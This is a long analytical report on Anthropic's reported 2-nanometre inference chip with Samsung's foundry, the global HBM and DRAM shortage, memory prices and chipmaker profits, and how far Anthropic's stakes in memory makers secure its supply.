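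"2-nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip. In Samsung's version, the gate, which switches a transistor's current, surrounds the channel that the current flows through. This reduces leakage and saves power (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A variant for data-centre chips was due to enter production later in the year. SiliconANGLE also noted that Anthropic's chip might use HBM, which Samsung makes too. OpenAI had shown its first processor, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño, only a few days before, so Anthropic was following OpenAI as well as Google and Amazon.

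Earlier reports had described only talks, but on 14 July Zafar relayed a report that Samsung's foundry had won the order. According to that report, sources expected the order to help the business grow again and end its losses. In August, Martindale wrote that Anthropic was helping to design the chip for inference as part of a "multi-chip" strategy. Samsung's role as manufacturer was still reported but not confirmed.

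The July report that Samsung had won the contract seems to have been premature. On 12 October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* summarised a newer account in which Samsung "may be on the verge" of securing the deal. The two reports could, however, describe different stages of the same negotiation.

According to the October account, which is the most detailed, Broadcom is handling the design and implementation. The chip would perform about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, draw 1,300 watts and have 192 GB of HBM3E, or 288 GB if the design allows. The first production run would be about 200,000 chips, whereas custom accelerator projects normally run to millions.

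These figures fit the earlier prediction in Liu (2026), *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, that Anthropic would aim for cheaper inference rather than top performance. Both memory sizes suggest eight stacks, of 24 GB or 36 GB each. Eight HBM3E stacks deliver 9.8 TB per second when each stack's 1,024 connections run at the maximum speed of 9.6 gigabits per second. The table compares the reported design with accelerators that Anthropic already uses or has ordered, using their makers' approximate figures. The last column is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth.

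| Accelerator | 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chip, as reported | 4,000 trillion | up to 9.8 TB/s (estimate) | 408 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 trillion | 4.9 TB/s | 514 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,614 trillion | 7.4 TB/s | 624 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 5,000 trillion | 8 TB/s | 625 |
| AMD MI450 series | 20,000 trillion | 19.6 TB/s | 1,020 |

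A low number in the last column suits decoding. With 8-bit weights, each byte that the accelerator reads supports two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every conversation in the batch. Leaving aside the KV caches, Anthropic's chip would need about 200 conversations in a batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the AMD chip would need about 510. Long conversations rarely allow batches of either size, so some arithmetic capacity goes unused on both chips, but Anthropic would pay for less unused capacity. The design is otherwise unambitious, with half the bandwidth of AMD's accelerator and an outgoing generation of memory, HBM3E. Anthropic seems to want a cheap chip that is adequate for decoding.

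The order might bring Samsung's foundry about $270 million, though that estimate rests on several guesses. It assumes that each chip contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, of nearly the largest size a factory can print, that half of the roughly 60 dies on a wafer work, and that the foundry charges $20,000 a wafer. One wafer would then supply 15 chips, and the order would take about 13,300 wafers. The Tesla contract of 2025 is about 60 times larger. This order can't end the foundry's losses on its own, whatever the sources in July expected.

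The memory could easily bring in more than the processor. At eight stacks per chip, Anthropic would need 1.6 million stacks, which would cost $480 million to $800 million at $300 to $500 each. Samsung would like to sell both but can't count on it. Chey's remark suggests that Anthropic also approached SK hynix for the chip's memory, and a buyer so worried about supply would be foolish to rely on one supplier.

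The order matters to Samsung mainly because much larger ones could follow if the first batch works. The October account suggests that Anthropic is using that batch to test whether the project is viable, since its own chip would also need its own networking, racks, power supply and cooling. At 2 kW each, including that equipment, 200,000 chips would use about 0.4 gigawatts, less than 3% of the capacity in the deals Anthropic made in the year from October 2025. Samsung could also use the order to show other AI chip designers that a demanding customer trusts its 2-nanometre process. Its 7.2% share of the foundry market suggests that many of them still need convincing.

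Samsung has a further advantage in these negotiations because every designer of AI accelerators needs HBM. On the day it published the Anthropic story, Design & Reuse also listed a report that AMD's chief executive had visited Samsung to obtain HBM and that Samsung wanted foundry orders in return. Nobody has reported that Samsung asked Anthropic for the same thing, but if it asked AMD, it had the same reason to ask Anthropic. Anthropic also had a reason to agree, since a second foundry would reduce its dependence on TSMC, though not on East Asia. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that the listing documents discussed Anthropic's reliance on a few makers of processors and memory, mainly East Asian companies.

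Anthropic was still working on chips in the run-up to its listing, and was testing how much of an advantage its own models could give it in designing them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. A new accelerator usually takes about two years from design to volume production, so a project without a committed design in July 2026 would normally bring a foundry such as Samsung's little revenue before 2028. With enough help from Claude, that revenue might come sooner. As of early December 2026, the chip appeared to be a real project and Samsung its likely manufacturer, but the foundry order remained unconfirmed.

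### Claude at Samsung

Samsung has also become a large user of Claude. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, partnered with Anthropic in July to provide Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung affiliates, according to Lee's article on the listing. In 2023, Samsung had banned its staff from using outside chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

The rollout would add little to Anthropic's revenue. Even at $100 per employee per month, probably a high estimate for a bulk contract, it would bring in $84 million a year, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Samsung SDS may gain proportionally more, since it also helps other Korean businesses build Claude into their systems and can show them the rollout as an example. The rollout is less closely connected to Samsung's chip business than Micron's use of Claude is to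 its memory sales. Micron included both in the same agreement, while Samsung SDS is a separate company with its own reasons to sell AI services.

### Planning factories in a boom-and-bust business

All three chipmakers have reason to want early knowledge of a large buyer's plans, because the memory business goes through booms and busts. In the last bust, Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, and it lost $5.8 billion. In calendar 2023, SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost almost twice as much. Three years later, Micron's DRAM revenue was $39.8 billion in a single quarter, more than two and a half times its total revenue for the 2023 financial year.

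The memory market moves through booms and busts because new factories take two years or more to build. Chipmakers have to decide during a boom how much to produce after it. They tend to expand at the same time, and the new output may arrive when demand has weakened. Buyers then choose on price, because one company's standard DRAM is much like another's, and chipmakers keep producing even at a loss because idle factories cost so much.

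Shortages also inflate the orders chipmakers receive. Suppose Anthropic wants one more gigawatt of accelerators and discusses it with three cloud providers, each of which reserves memory in the hope of winning the business. On the earlier estimate of four million HBM stacks per gigawatt, the chipmakers would receive orders for 12 million stacks. Once Anthropic chose a provider, the other two would cancel their orders, which total eight million stacks. A chipmaker that talks to Anthropic directly can find out that the three orders are for one project.

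A chipmaker could also get early warning of a change in technology. A new model design can cut the memory each conversation needs severalfold, as DeepSeek-V3's did. Engineers who study Claude's workloads with Anthropic might learn of such a change before it affected orders, and their company could then shift production between HBM, ordinary DRAM and flash.

Such knowledge has limited value. A buyer in a shortage has a strong incentive to exaggerate its needs, because at worst it gets too much memory, and it may be able to cancel the order. A forecast becomes reliable when the buyer has to pay for the amount it predicted, and none of the disclosed terms shows that Anthropic has to.

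Anthropic is also only one customer. Its deals imply roughly 12 million HBM stacks a year if the partners deliver the machines evenly over five years, or $6 billion a year at an assumed $500 a stack. Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter put the whole HBM market at around $80 billion a year, so Anthropic would account for about 7 or 8%. That share is worth planning for, but a chipmaker that knew Anthropic's needs exactly would still have to guess at demand from the rest of the market.

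### Memory designed for one customer

A closer relationship might also help the chipmakers avoid the price competition that makes busts painful. Buyers can swap one company's ordinary server DRAM modules for another's because JEDEC, the industry's standards body, defines the connections and signals. HBM follows a JEDEC standard too, but it sits in the same package as the accelerator, and the accelerator's designer has to test each supplier's version before approving it. SK hynix's delays with HBM4 show how long that can take.

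With custom HBM, the customer decides what some of the circuits in the base die do. The customer might move the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, from the accelerator to the base die to free space for arithmetic. But an accelerator without its own controller can't use a standard stack. If the supplier raises its price or has production trouble, the customer has to redesign a chip before it can switch suppliers.

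In September 2025, Micron told investors that it would offer custom base dies with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, and that it expected higher margins on them than on the standard version.

Custom HBM also carries a risk for the chipmaker. If the customer cancels an order, the chipmaker can't sell the stacks to someone else, as it could with standard HBM, because they are built around that customer's circuits. The customer can also avoid depending on one chipmaker by owning the base-die design and having two or three chipmakers stack their DRAM on it.

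Much of this probably did not apply to Anthropic in 2026. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD choose the HBM for the accelerators Anthropic rents. Anthropic's own chip would reportedly use HBM3E, whose base die leaves little room for customisation, and the cost of a special design would be spread over only 1.6 million stacks. A later chip might use memory customised for Claude. Customised SSDs may come first, because a manufacturer can adapt a drive's firmware to one customer without changing the flash chips.

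### The risk of alarming other customers

If a chipmaker works closely with Anthropic, rivals such as OpenAI or Google may fear that Anthropic will get memory first in a shortage. They may also fear that their secrets will leak, since a company planning a new accelerator has to tell its memory suppliers a lot about it, sometimes years in advance.

The chipmakers have tried to supply AI companies broadly, and none of the three has announced an exclusive arrangement with Anthropic. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent in October 2025 to supply OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and OpenAI gave a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. King reported that Nvidia and SK Group announced a partnership during the South Korean president's visit to Silicon Valley, the same visit at which Chey spoke about Anthropic.

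A customer worried that its HBM supplier will favor Anthropic has few alternatives, because all three suppliers own Anthropic shares. Samsung had already sold its entire 2027 output by October, so losing a customer would hardly affect it. Losing customers would matter more in a glut, when buyers could again choose among the three suppliers and might avoid any that had favored Anthropic.

Samsung's foundry is more exposed to conflicts of interest. Designers of logic chips can go to TSMC, which sells no chips of its own and has long used this to reassure customers. Samsung makes its own phones, processors and memory, and it now owns part of Anthropic, whose rivals it wants as foundry customers. Its work for Nvidia and Tesla suggests that such conflicts don't deter every customer. OpenAI, which has its own processor to manufacture, would be harder to win over because it competes directly with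 Anthropic.

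## How scarce memory is and how long that may last

Anthropic gains little from a chipmaker's favour once memory is plentiful, so much of the value of the May investments depends on how long the shortage lasts. By late 2026, ordinary DRAM cost about four times as much as a year earlier, and the three chipmakers had already promised customers most of their 2027 output.

### How HBM is made

Factories make all DRAM on silicon wafers 300 mm across, building the circuits in hundreds of steps over about three months. For ordinary DRAM, the manufacturer then tests the chips, cuts them from the wafer and packages them.

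HBM takes more work to make than ordinary DRAM. Each chip needs thousands of vertical copper connections through the silicon, so the manufacturer etches deep holes in the wafer, fills them with metal, and grinds the back until the wafer is thinner than a human hair. It then tests the chips, bonds eight or 12 good ones on top of a base die, and tests the finished stack. Another company, usually TSMC, mounts the stack beside an accelerator.

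At each step, some chips fail, and stacking makes the losses worse because one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each bond works 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks survive (0.98^8), but only 78% of 12-layer stacks do (0.98^12).

HBM chips are also bigger. Micron said in 2023 that an HBM3E chip was roughly twice the size of an ordinary DDR5 chip of the same capacity. In 2024 it put the overall cost in factory capacity at about three to one, meaning that a gigabyte of HBM3E uses up three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5. The two figures fit together if extra losses leave HBM with about two-thirds of the yield of ordinary DRAM:

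wafers per gigabyte, relative to DDR5 = relative chip area / relative yield = 2 / 0.67 ≈ 3

Micron expected a higher ratio for HBM4, and later generations are unlikely to lower it. Samsung told investors in October that larger chips and more metal wiring will limit output of HBM4E and HBM5, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

Anthropic's computing deals imply 280 petabytes of HBM a year. If each gigabyte of HBM takes the factory capacity of three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, making that much would take the capacity for 840 petabytes of ordinary DRAM. That is enough for more than 50 million laptops with 16 GB each.

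Some customers have responded to the shortage by ordering HBM stacks with fewer layers. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK hynix confirmed this on its October earnings call and said customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. With 24 chips, a manufacturer can make two stacks of 12 or three of eight, so a customer who accepts less memory per stack can build more accelerators. If the chips also become denser, each stack loses less memory. Twelve layers of 24-gigabit chips hold 36 GB, and eight layers of 32-gigabit chips hold 32 GB.

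### Why supply responds slowly

Jaejune Kim of Samsung's memory business said in July that a new factory takes more than three years to start production (董, *三星电话会：存储供不应求"明年比今年更紧张"*). He did not expect much new supply before 2028. A factory can start sooner if its building already exists. SK hynix planned to bring its M15X plant in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly to make HBM4.

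Chipmakers used to get much of their growth from existing factories by shrinking circuits to fit more bits on each wafer, but that has become harder. On the October call, SK hynix's managers said that more investment and more factories do not mean more supply, because advanced products need more processing steps and finer circuits no longer add as many bits (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*). SK hynix profits from scarcity, so it has reason to say this, but the physics of HBM supports the claim.

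The chipmakers have the money to expand faster. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter exceeded its planned capital spending for all of 2026, and SK hynix's was about twice its own plan for the year. SK hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. Some of the delay is unavoidable because a cleanroom takes more than a few months to build, but the companies are also choosing to hold back because they remember the last bust.

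The quickest way to get more HBM is to take wafers from ordinary DRAM, but chipmakers had limited reason to do that in 2026. Ordinary DRAM had been more profitable for Micron, which said in September that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap between its profit margins on the two products (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点*). Anthropic's demand for HBM therefore has to compete with cloud companies' demand for ordinary server memory, which Anthropic's agents also need.

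### Prices

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the chipmakers every month or quarter. The table gives TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM, using revised figures where TrendForce issued them during the quarter.

| Quarter | Expected change from previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | down 8–13% |
| Q2 2025 | up 3–8% |
| Q3 2025 | up 10–15% |
| Q4 2025 | up 18–23% |
| Q1 2026 | up 90–95% |
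| Q2 2026 | up 58–63% |
| Q3 2026 | up 13–18% |
| Q4 2026 | up 10–15% |

The third-quarter figure for 2026 comes from TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and the fourth-quarter figure comes from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). At the middle of each range, a module that cost $100 at the end of 2025 would cost about $400 at the end of 2026.

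Other reports suggest that prices rose faster. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites press reports, collected by TrendForce, of increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. These figures are probably too high as market averages. TrendForce figures in Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) show that DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter. If shipments grew by about 5%, in line with the forecast for Samsung that S&P Global (2026) reported, average prices rose by about 19%.

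NAND flash prices rose too. TechNews described contract prices as already at a record high in July, and TrendForce expected them to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter, faster than prices for ordinary DRAM.

HBM is different because buyers usually settle prices a year ahead. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce gave a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. The earlier estimate of what Anthropic's needs would cost assumed $500 for a 24 GB stack, which is too low for 2027. At TrendForce's prices, such a stack would cost $576 to $1,056, and 280 petabytes would cost $6.7 billion to $12.3 billion a year instead of about $6 billion.

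Memory price increases slowed in the second half of 2026, but the shortage may not have eased. Yicai reports that long-term contracts with price caps covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter, and that phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could pay. Either would hold down the average increase even if customers still wanted far more memory than they could get.

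*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This can't refer to total output, since TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. The sources may have meant supply to buyers without long-term contracts, who get what is left.

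### Profits

Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won on revenue of 195.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 55% (김, 2026, *삼성전자 분기 영업익 107조 시대…'75조'주주환원 향방 1월 결정*). A year earlier, Samsung (2025) had reported 12.2 trillion won on revenue of 86.1 trillion. Profit therefore rose by 95.2 trillion won, or 87% of the 109.2 trillion won increase in revenue. The growth came mostly from customers paying more for similar quantities of chips, since making more chips would have raised costs much more.

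Samsung's company-wide margin understates its pricing power in memory. The chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, a 72% margin, even though it includes a foundry business that analysts think is still losing money.

The other two chipmakers were even more profitable relative to their size. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, an operating margin of 80%. Micron's revenue reached $54.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 3 September, with a gross margin of 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Gross margin is calculated before subtracting research and administrative costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the Korean figures.

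### What "sold out" means

All three chipmakers have described 2027 as largely spoken for, but they were not describing the same thing.

| | Position for 2027 | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | All HBM sold, at agreed prices | 10 signed, 10 in negotiation |
| SK hynix | HBM volumes and prices agreed | 14 signed, covering over half of 2027–28 capacity |
| Micron | Over 75% of output committed, including most HBM | 26 signed, some running to 2031 |

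Samsung made the narrowest claim, which covers one product in one year and is the easiest to check. Samsung also wants long-term agreements for 60–70% of its 2030 capacity. *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"* (권, 2026) reports that car and phone makers, not just AI companies, now ask for these agreements.

SK hynix went much further, saying that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively" sold out through 2029. According to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026), signed agreements cover a little over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, and SK hynix added demand it was still discussing with customers. Those customers have specific purchasing plans but could easily change them. The claim is therefore a fair description of demand in October 2026 but a poor guide to demand in 2029.

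Micron gave the most financial detail. According to 鲍, its agreements oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. The contracted revenue still to come is about $150 billion. Micron expected revenue of $61.5 billion in the following quarter, so the contracts are worth less than nine months of sales at current prices. The $150 billion may count only guaranteed minimum prices, in which case the contracts protect Micron much less against a fall in price than against a collapse in volume.

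3DM's *AI吃掉全部产能！三星、海力士、美光2027年内存已提前卖光* (2026) overstated Micron's sales when it reported in August that all three chipmakers had sold their entire 2027 output of DRAM and HBM. Almost two months later, Micron put its own commitments at over 75%.

### Phones, computers and cloud budgets

The same 3DM article reports that most buyers were allocated only 60–70% of the memory they had requested for 2027. Buyers tend to request more than they need during a shortage, so the true shortfall was probably smaller. The article also reports that Microsoft had raised the price of its Xbox Series X and S consoles and that Nintendo planned to raise the American price of the Switch 2 from September.

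Phone makers kept cutting production in the fourth quarter as their stocks of cheaper memory ran out, according to TrendForce findings summarised by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. Those cuts would normally push memory prices down, but chipmakers moved the freed capacity to servers, so supply to phone makers stayed tight. PC makers also faced weak sales, but they kept buying memory because they expected even less supply in 2027. Some were considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money.

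Buyers of consumer memory are paying high prices. Micron earned an 88% margin on it in a quarter when its client business was the only unit whose shipments fell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

Samsung both sells memory and uses it in its own products. Its devices division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter (조, 2026, *영업이익 100조 넘은 삼성전자…배당금은 얼마 받나?*). Memory costs were only part of the reason, since materials and shipping costs also hurt appliances, and higher phone prices helped the mobile business. The chip division's profit was more than 130 times the devices division's loss.

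Cloud companies can pay more than phone makers, but memory is taking up a growing share of their budgets too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the largest cloud companies would raise capital spending by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Memory and storage would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

By those percentages, if the companies spent $100 in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and cooling, would fall from $105 to $95 between those two years. But SK hynix expects the electricity capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, and they can hardly equip twice the capacity while spending less on everything except memory. Either their budgets will grow faster than TrendForce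 forecast, or they will spend less on memory than these figures imply, by paying lower prices or building later.

Anthropic will feel this mainly in what Amazon, Google and its other suppliers charge for computing.

### The expansion plans

In June, Samsung and SK Group announced very large investments in South Korea. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) gives a total of about 2,450 trillion won for 2026 to 2040, about $1.5 trillion at the exchange rate of the time. About 2,100 trillion won of that is for semiconductors. Argus Media's *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) gives a total of 2,655 trillion won for Samsung.

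The difference of 205 trillion won probably comes from counting different companies. Argus's total includes batteries and energy storage, which are the business of Samsung SDI, a separate listed company in the same group. The lower figure is the right one for Samsung Electronics because it comes from the company's formal disclosure of its own investments.

Neither total is much use for predicting supply before 2030. Samsung announced its plan at a government event in the presidential office, gave no date for a board decision, and described the plan as a guideline that could change. Spread evenly over 15 years, 2,100 trillion won is 140 trillion a year, nearly twice the 76.8 trillion that Samsung planned to spend on its chip division in 2026, so most of the money would come later. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's capital spending was 31.5% below what analysts expected, according to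 S&P Global.

SK hynix's plan totals 1,100 trillion won. Argus reports that 600 trillion will go to a cluster of factories in Yongin, where SK hynix now plans to finish the fourth factory by 2033, 12 years earlier than previously planned. Annual spending is more informative about the next few years. SK hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and expects a large increase in 2027, when its first Yongin factory is due to raise production.

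Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the six months from September 2026 and more in the six months after that. Most of the increase is for buildings, not equipment, so it will add little output before 2028.

Chinese makers could add supply sooner. Counterpoint's figures imply that CXMT's DRAM revenue grew about eightfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though much of that came from higher prices. EconoTimes reports that most of the factory capacity planned in China should become available within two years and may hold down DRAM contract prices. American export controls limit CXMT's access to the most advanced equipment, so it is more likely to supply memory for phones and PCs than HBM for Claude. That would still help Anthropic a little, because the three chipmakers could move more wafers from phone memory to server memory.

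### How quickly earlier booms ended

Memory prices have fallen fast before. In September 2018, at the end of a boom that cloud companies helped cause, the contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip was $8.19. By July 2019 it was $2.94, a fall of 64% in ten months. Samsung's chip division earned 13.7 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018 and 4.1 trillion two quarters later.

The next bust was worse. The division went from a profit of 10 trillion won in the second quarter of 2022 to a loss of 4.6 trillion in the first quarter of 2023. It was still losing money that autumn, when the whole company earned only 2.43 trillion won (TechPowerUp, 2023). The recovery was disappointing at first. In October 2024 the head of Samsung's chip business apologised for weak results after the company estimated its quarterly profit at 9.1 trillion won, as Hwang reports in *Samsung flags Q3 earnings shock;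 chip head apologizes for weak results*. Two years later, the company's profit for the same quarter was almost 12 times as large.

Prices fall this fast partly because of stockpiles. When buyers expect memory to cost more next quarter, they buy early and demand looks stronger than it is. When they expect it to cost less, they stop ordering and use what they have. The PC makers that were buying in late 2026 because they were worried about 2027 could cause this sort of drop later.

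Long-term contracts may soften the next downturn. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that the boom-and-bust pattern is giving way "for now" to something steadier. The deposits and the obligation to pay make these contracts stronger than a simple promise to buy. But SK hynix's contract prices follow the market within an agreed range, and nearly half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 has no signed agreement.

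### Shortage until 2030 or a glut in 2029

All three chipmakers expect the shortage to continue. SK hynix predicts it will last through 2030, and its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung expects tight supply through 2028. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and can't see when it will catch up with demand. All three benefit when customers believe these forecasts, because worried customers sign longer contracts and pay deposits.

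Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* forecasts a downturn in the memory market in 2029, after large additions of capacity in 2027 and 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also identifies overcapacity as a risk. Stock market investors seem worried too. SK hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its record results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears of slower AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by up to $100 billion if American technology companies cut back.

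Morningstar and the chipmakers agree that memory is scarce in the near term and that new factories will open from 2028. They disagree about whether demand will still be growing fast enough in 2029 to absorb the new factories' output.

Suppose, using invented supply figures, that supply covers 85% of demand in 2026 and grows by 20% in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 35% in 2029 as the new factories open. If demand grows by 25% a year, roughly SK hynix's forecast for 2027, supply covers 82% of demand in 2027, 85% in 2028 and 92% in 2029, so the shortage continues. But if demand grows by only 5% in 2029, supply reaches 109% of demand that year. With these or similar numbers, a single slow year for AI spending is enough to turn the shortage into a glut, and chipmakers will have committed to the factories before they know whether that year is coming.

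SK hynix is preparing for that possibility despite its forecast. According to 권 and 박, it will build the shells of its new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This is a sensible hedge, and it makes a severe glut somewhat less likely if Samsung and Micron do the same. CXMT may keep expanding anyway because it is trying to win market share.

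A memory shortage through 2027 looks very likely, because nobody can now build a factory in time to prevent it. The shortage will probably last through 2028, but SK hynix's forecast for 2030 is mostly a guess about AI demand. Good relations with the memory makers should matter most to Anthropic in 2027 and 2028, when AMD is due to deliver much of its two gigawatts and Anthropic's own chip might first reach volume production. By almost every forecast, the shortage will end before Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon does.

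A turn in the market would probably appear first in spot prices, which traders pay for small lots and which change daily. When spot prices fall well below contract prices, large buyers start asking for reductions. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Counterpoint expects these prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. Both forecasts therefore allow for flat prices in late 2027, but not for a fall in the first half.

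Stocks of unsold memory at the chipmakers and their customers would be another early sign, as would cuts to cloud companies' spending plans, which most update every quarter. A more unusual sign would be HBM customers going back to stacks of 12 or more layers. Those who now accept eight-layer stacks to get more of them would probably switch back once they could get as many as they wanted.

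## Whether a stake secures memory that a contract would not

If memory stays scarce through 2028, a supplier's promise is useful to Anthropic only if the supplier keeps it when another customer offers more. Anthropic said in May that its relationships with the three chipmakers would help it add computing capacity "reliably". But buying shares does not oblige a chipmaker to deliver anything. The shares make Anthropic's supply safer only if they come with binding contract terms or change how the chipmakers behave.

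### How memory reaches Anthropic

An HBM stack changes hands several times before Claude runs on it. For an Nvidia GPU that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, a memory maker sells the stack to Nvidia, TSMC mounts it beside the GPU, and another manufacturer builds the GPU into a server. SpaceX buys the server, and Anthropic pays to use it. Nvidia settled the HBM's price and volume long before then, in a negotiation that didn't involve Anthropic.

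The other accelerators reach Anthropic in a similar way. Google and Broadcom arrange the HBM for TPUs, Amazon and its suppliers for Trainium, and AMD for its own GPUs. Cloud companies and server manufacturers buy the ordinary DRAM and SSDs.

A chipmaker that wanted to favour Anthropic would therefore have few ways to do so. If Samsung shipped extra HBM to Google, Google would still decide who got the finished TPUs, and it needs many of them itself. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. For rented machines, a contract that obliges Google to provide the capacity protects Anthropic better than having a memory supplier as a shareholder.

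### The routes Anthropic can control

Anthropic has more say over the equipment it leases for Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres. *"HBM도 직접 조달"…증권신고서에 삼성·SK하이닉스 협상 거명* (이, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the prospectus that it procures HBM directly, along with AI chips. "Directly" is probably an overstatement, since the HBM comes inside leased equipment. Anthropic can choose the equipment and perhaps ask for a particular chipmaker's memory, but the company that builds the accelerators may still buy the HBM.

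These leases are part of Anthropic's strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", which *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes from the prospectus. Waiting to buy accelerators lets Anthropic choose newer chips and saves money if memory prices fall. But in a shortage, Anthropic can end up with a building and power and no memory to put in it. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so for a building that opens in January 2028 it has to order between July 2026 and January 2027. Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM before the end of that period.

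A custom chip would give Anthropic the most control, because Anthropic and its design partner would choose the HBM and negotiate for it. *From models to chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's supply request to SK hynix covered early design planning as well as the purchase of key components. However, the reported first production run is small and unlikely to matter before 2028.

Anthropic could also buy memory itself and supply it to the company that builds its servers, an arrangement called consignment. In a common variant, the customer negotiates the price and volume with the component maker, and the server builder then orders on those terms. Either method works well for SSDs and ordinary DRAM modules, which plug into a finished server. HBM is harder, because the stacks have to reach the packaging plant on time and the accelerator's designer must already have approved the memory maker's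 HBM. Nvidia in particular has little reason to let a cloud company's customer supply such an important part.

All these routes were still minor in 2026. In July, *엔비디아만 보던 삼성·SK하이닉스…오픈AI·앤스로픽과 '직거래'한다* (김, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as just entering a market that Nvidia and the cloud companies had led. An industry source told 전 in November that AI developers were trying to get around the supply bottleneck at GPU makers. The source expected such direct deals to grow but said their volumes were not yet large.

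### Supplier dependence in the prospectus

When Anthropic warned about HBM supply in November, it also warned that a manufacturer might change how it divides its output among customers, 전 reports. By then all three companies owned Anthropic shares, and Micron also had a supply agreement. *삼성·SK하이닉스 빠진 엔스로픽 반도체 동맹…TSMC·마이크론은 대규모 투자* (조, 2026) reports that Micron also joined Nvidia and TSMC in a further investment tied to the stock market listing, while Samsung and SK hynix did not.

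Such warnings are partly routine, but guaranteed volumes from all three chipmakers would have been good news for investors, so Anthropic would have had good reason to disclose them.

Anthropic's chief executive reportedly mentioned supply agreements with Samsung and SK hynix in July, but the agreements may not have fixed any volumes. One account of the remark, 金融界's *Anthropic自研芯片正式落地，携手三星SK海力士，500亿布局AI算力* (2026), carries a notice that AI generated the text from other parties' data. Three months later, 이's headline refers to negotiations with both companies mentioned in the prospectus.

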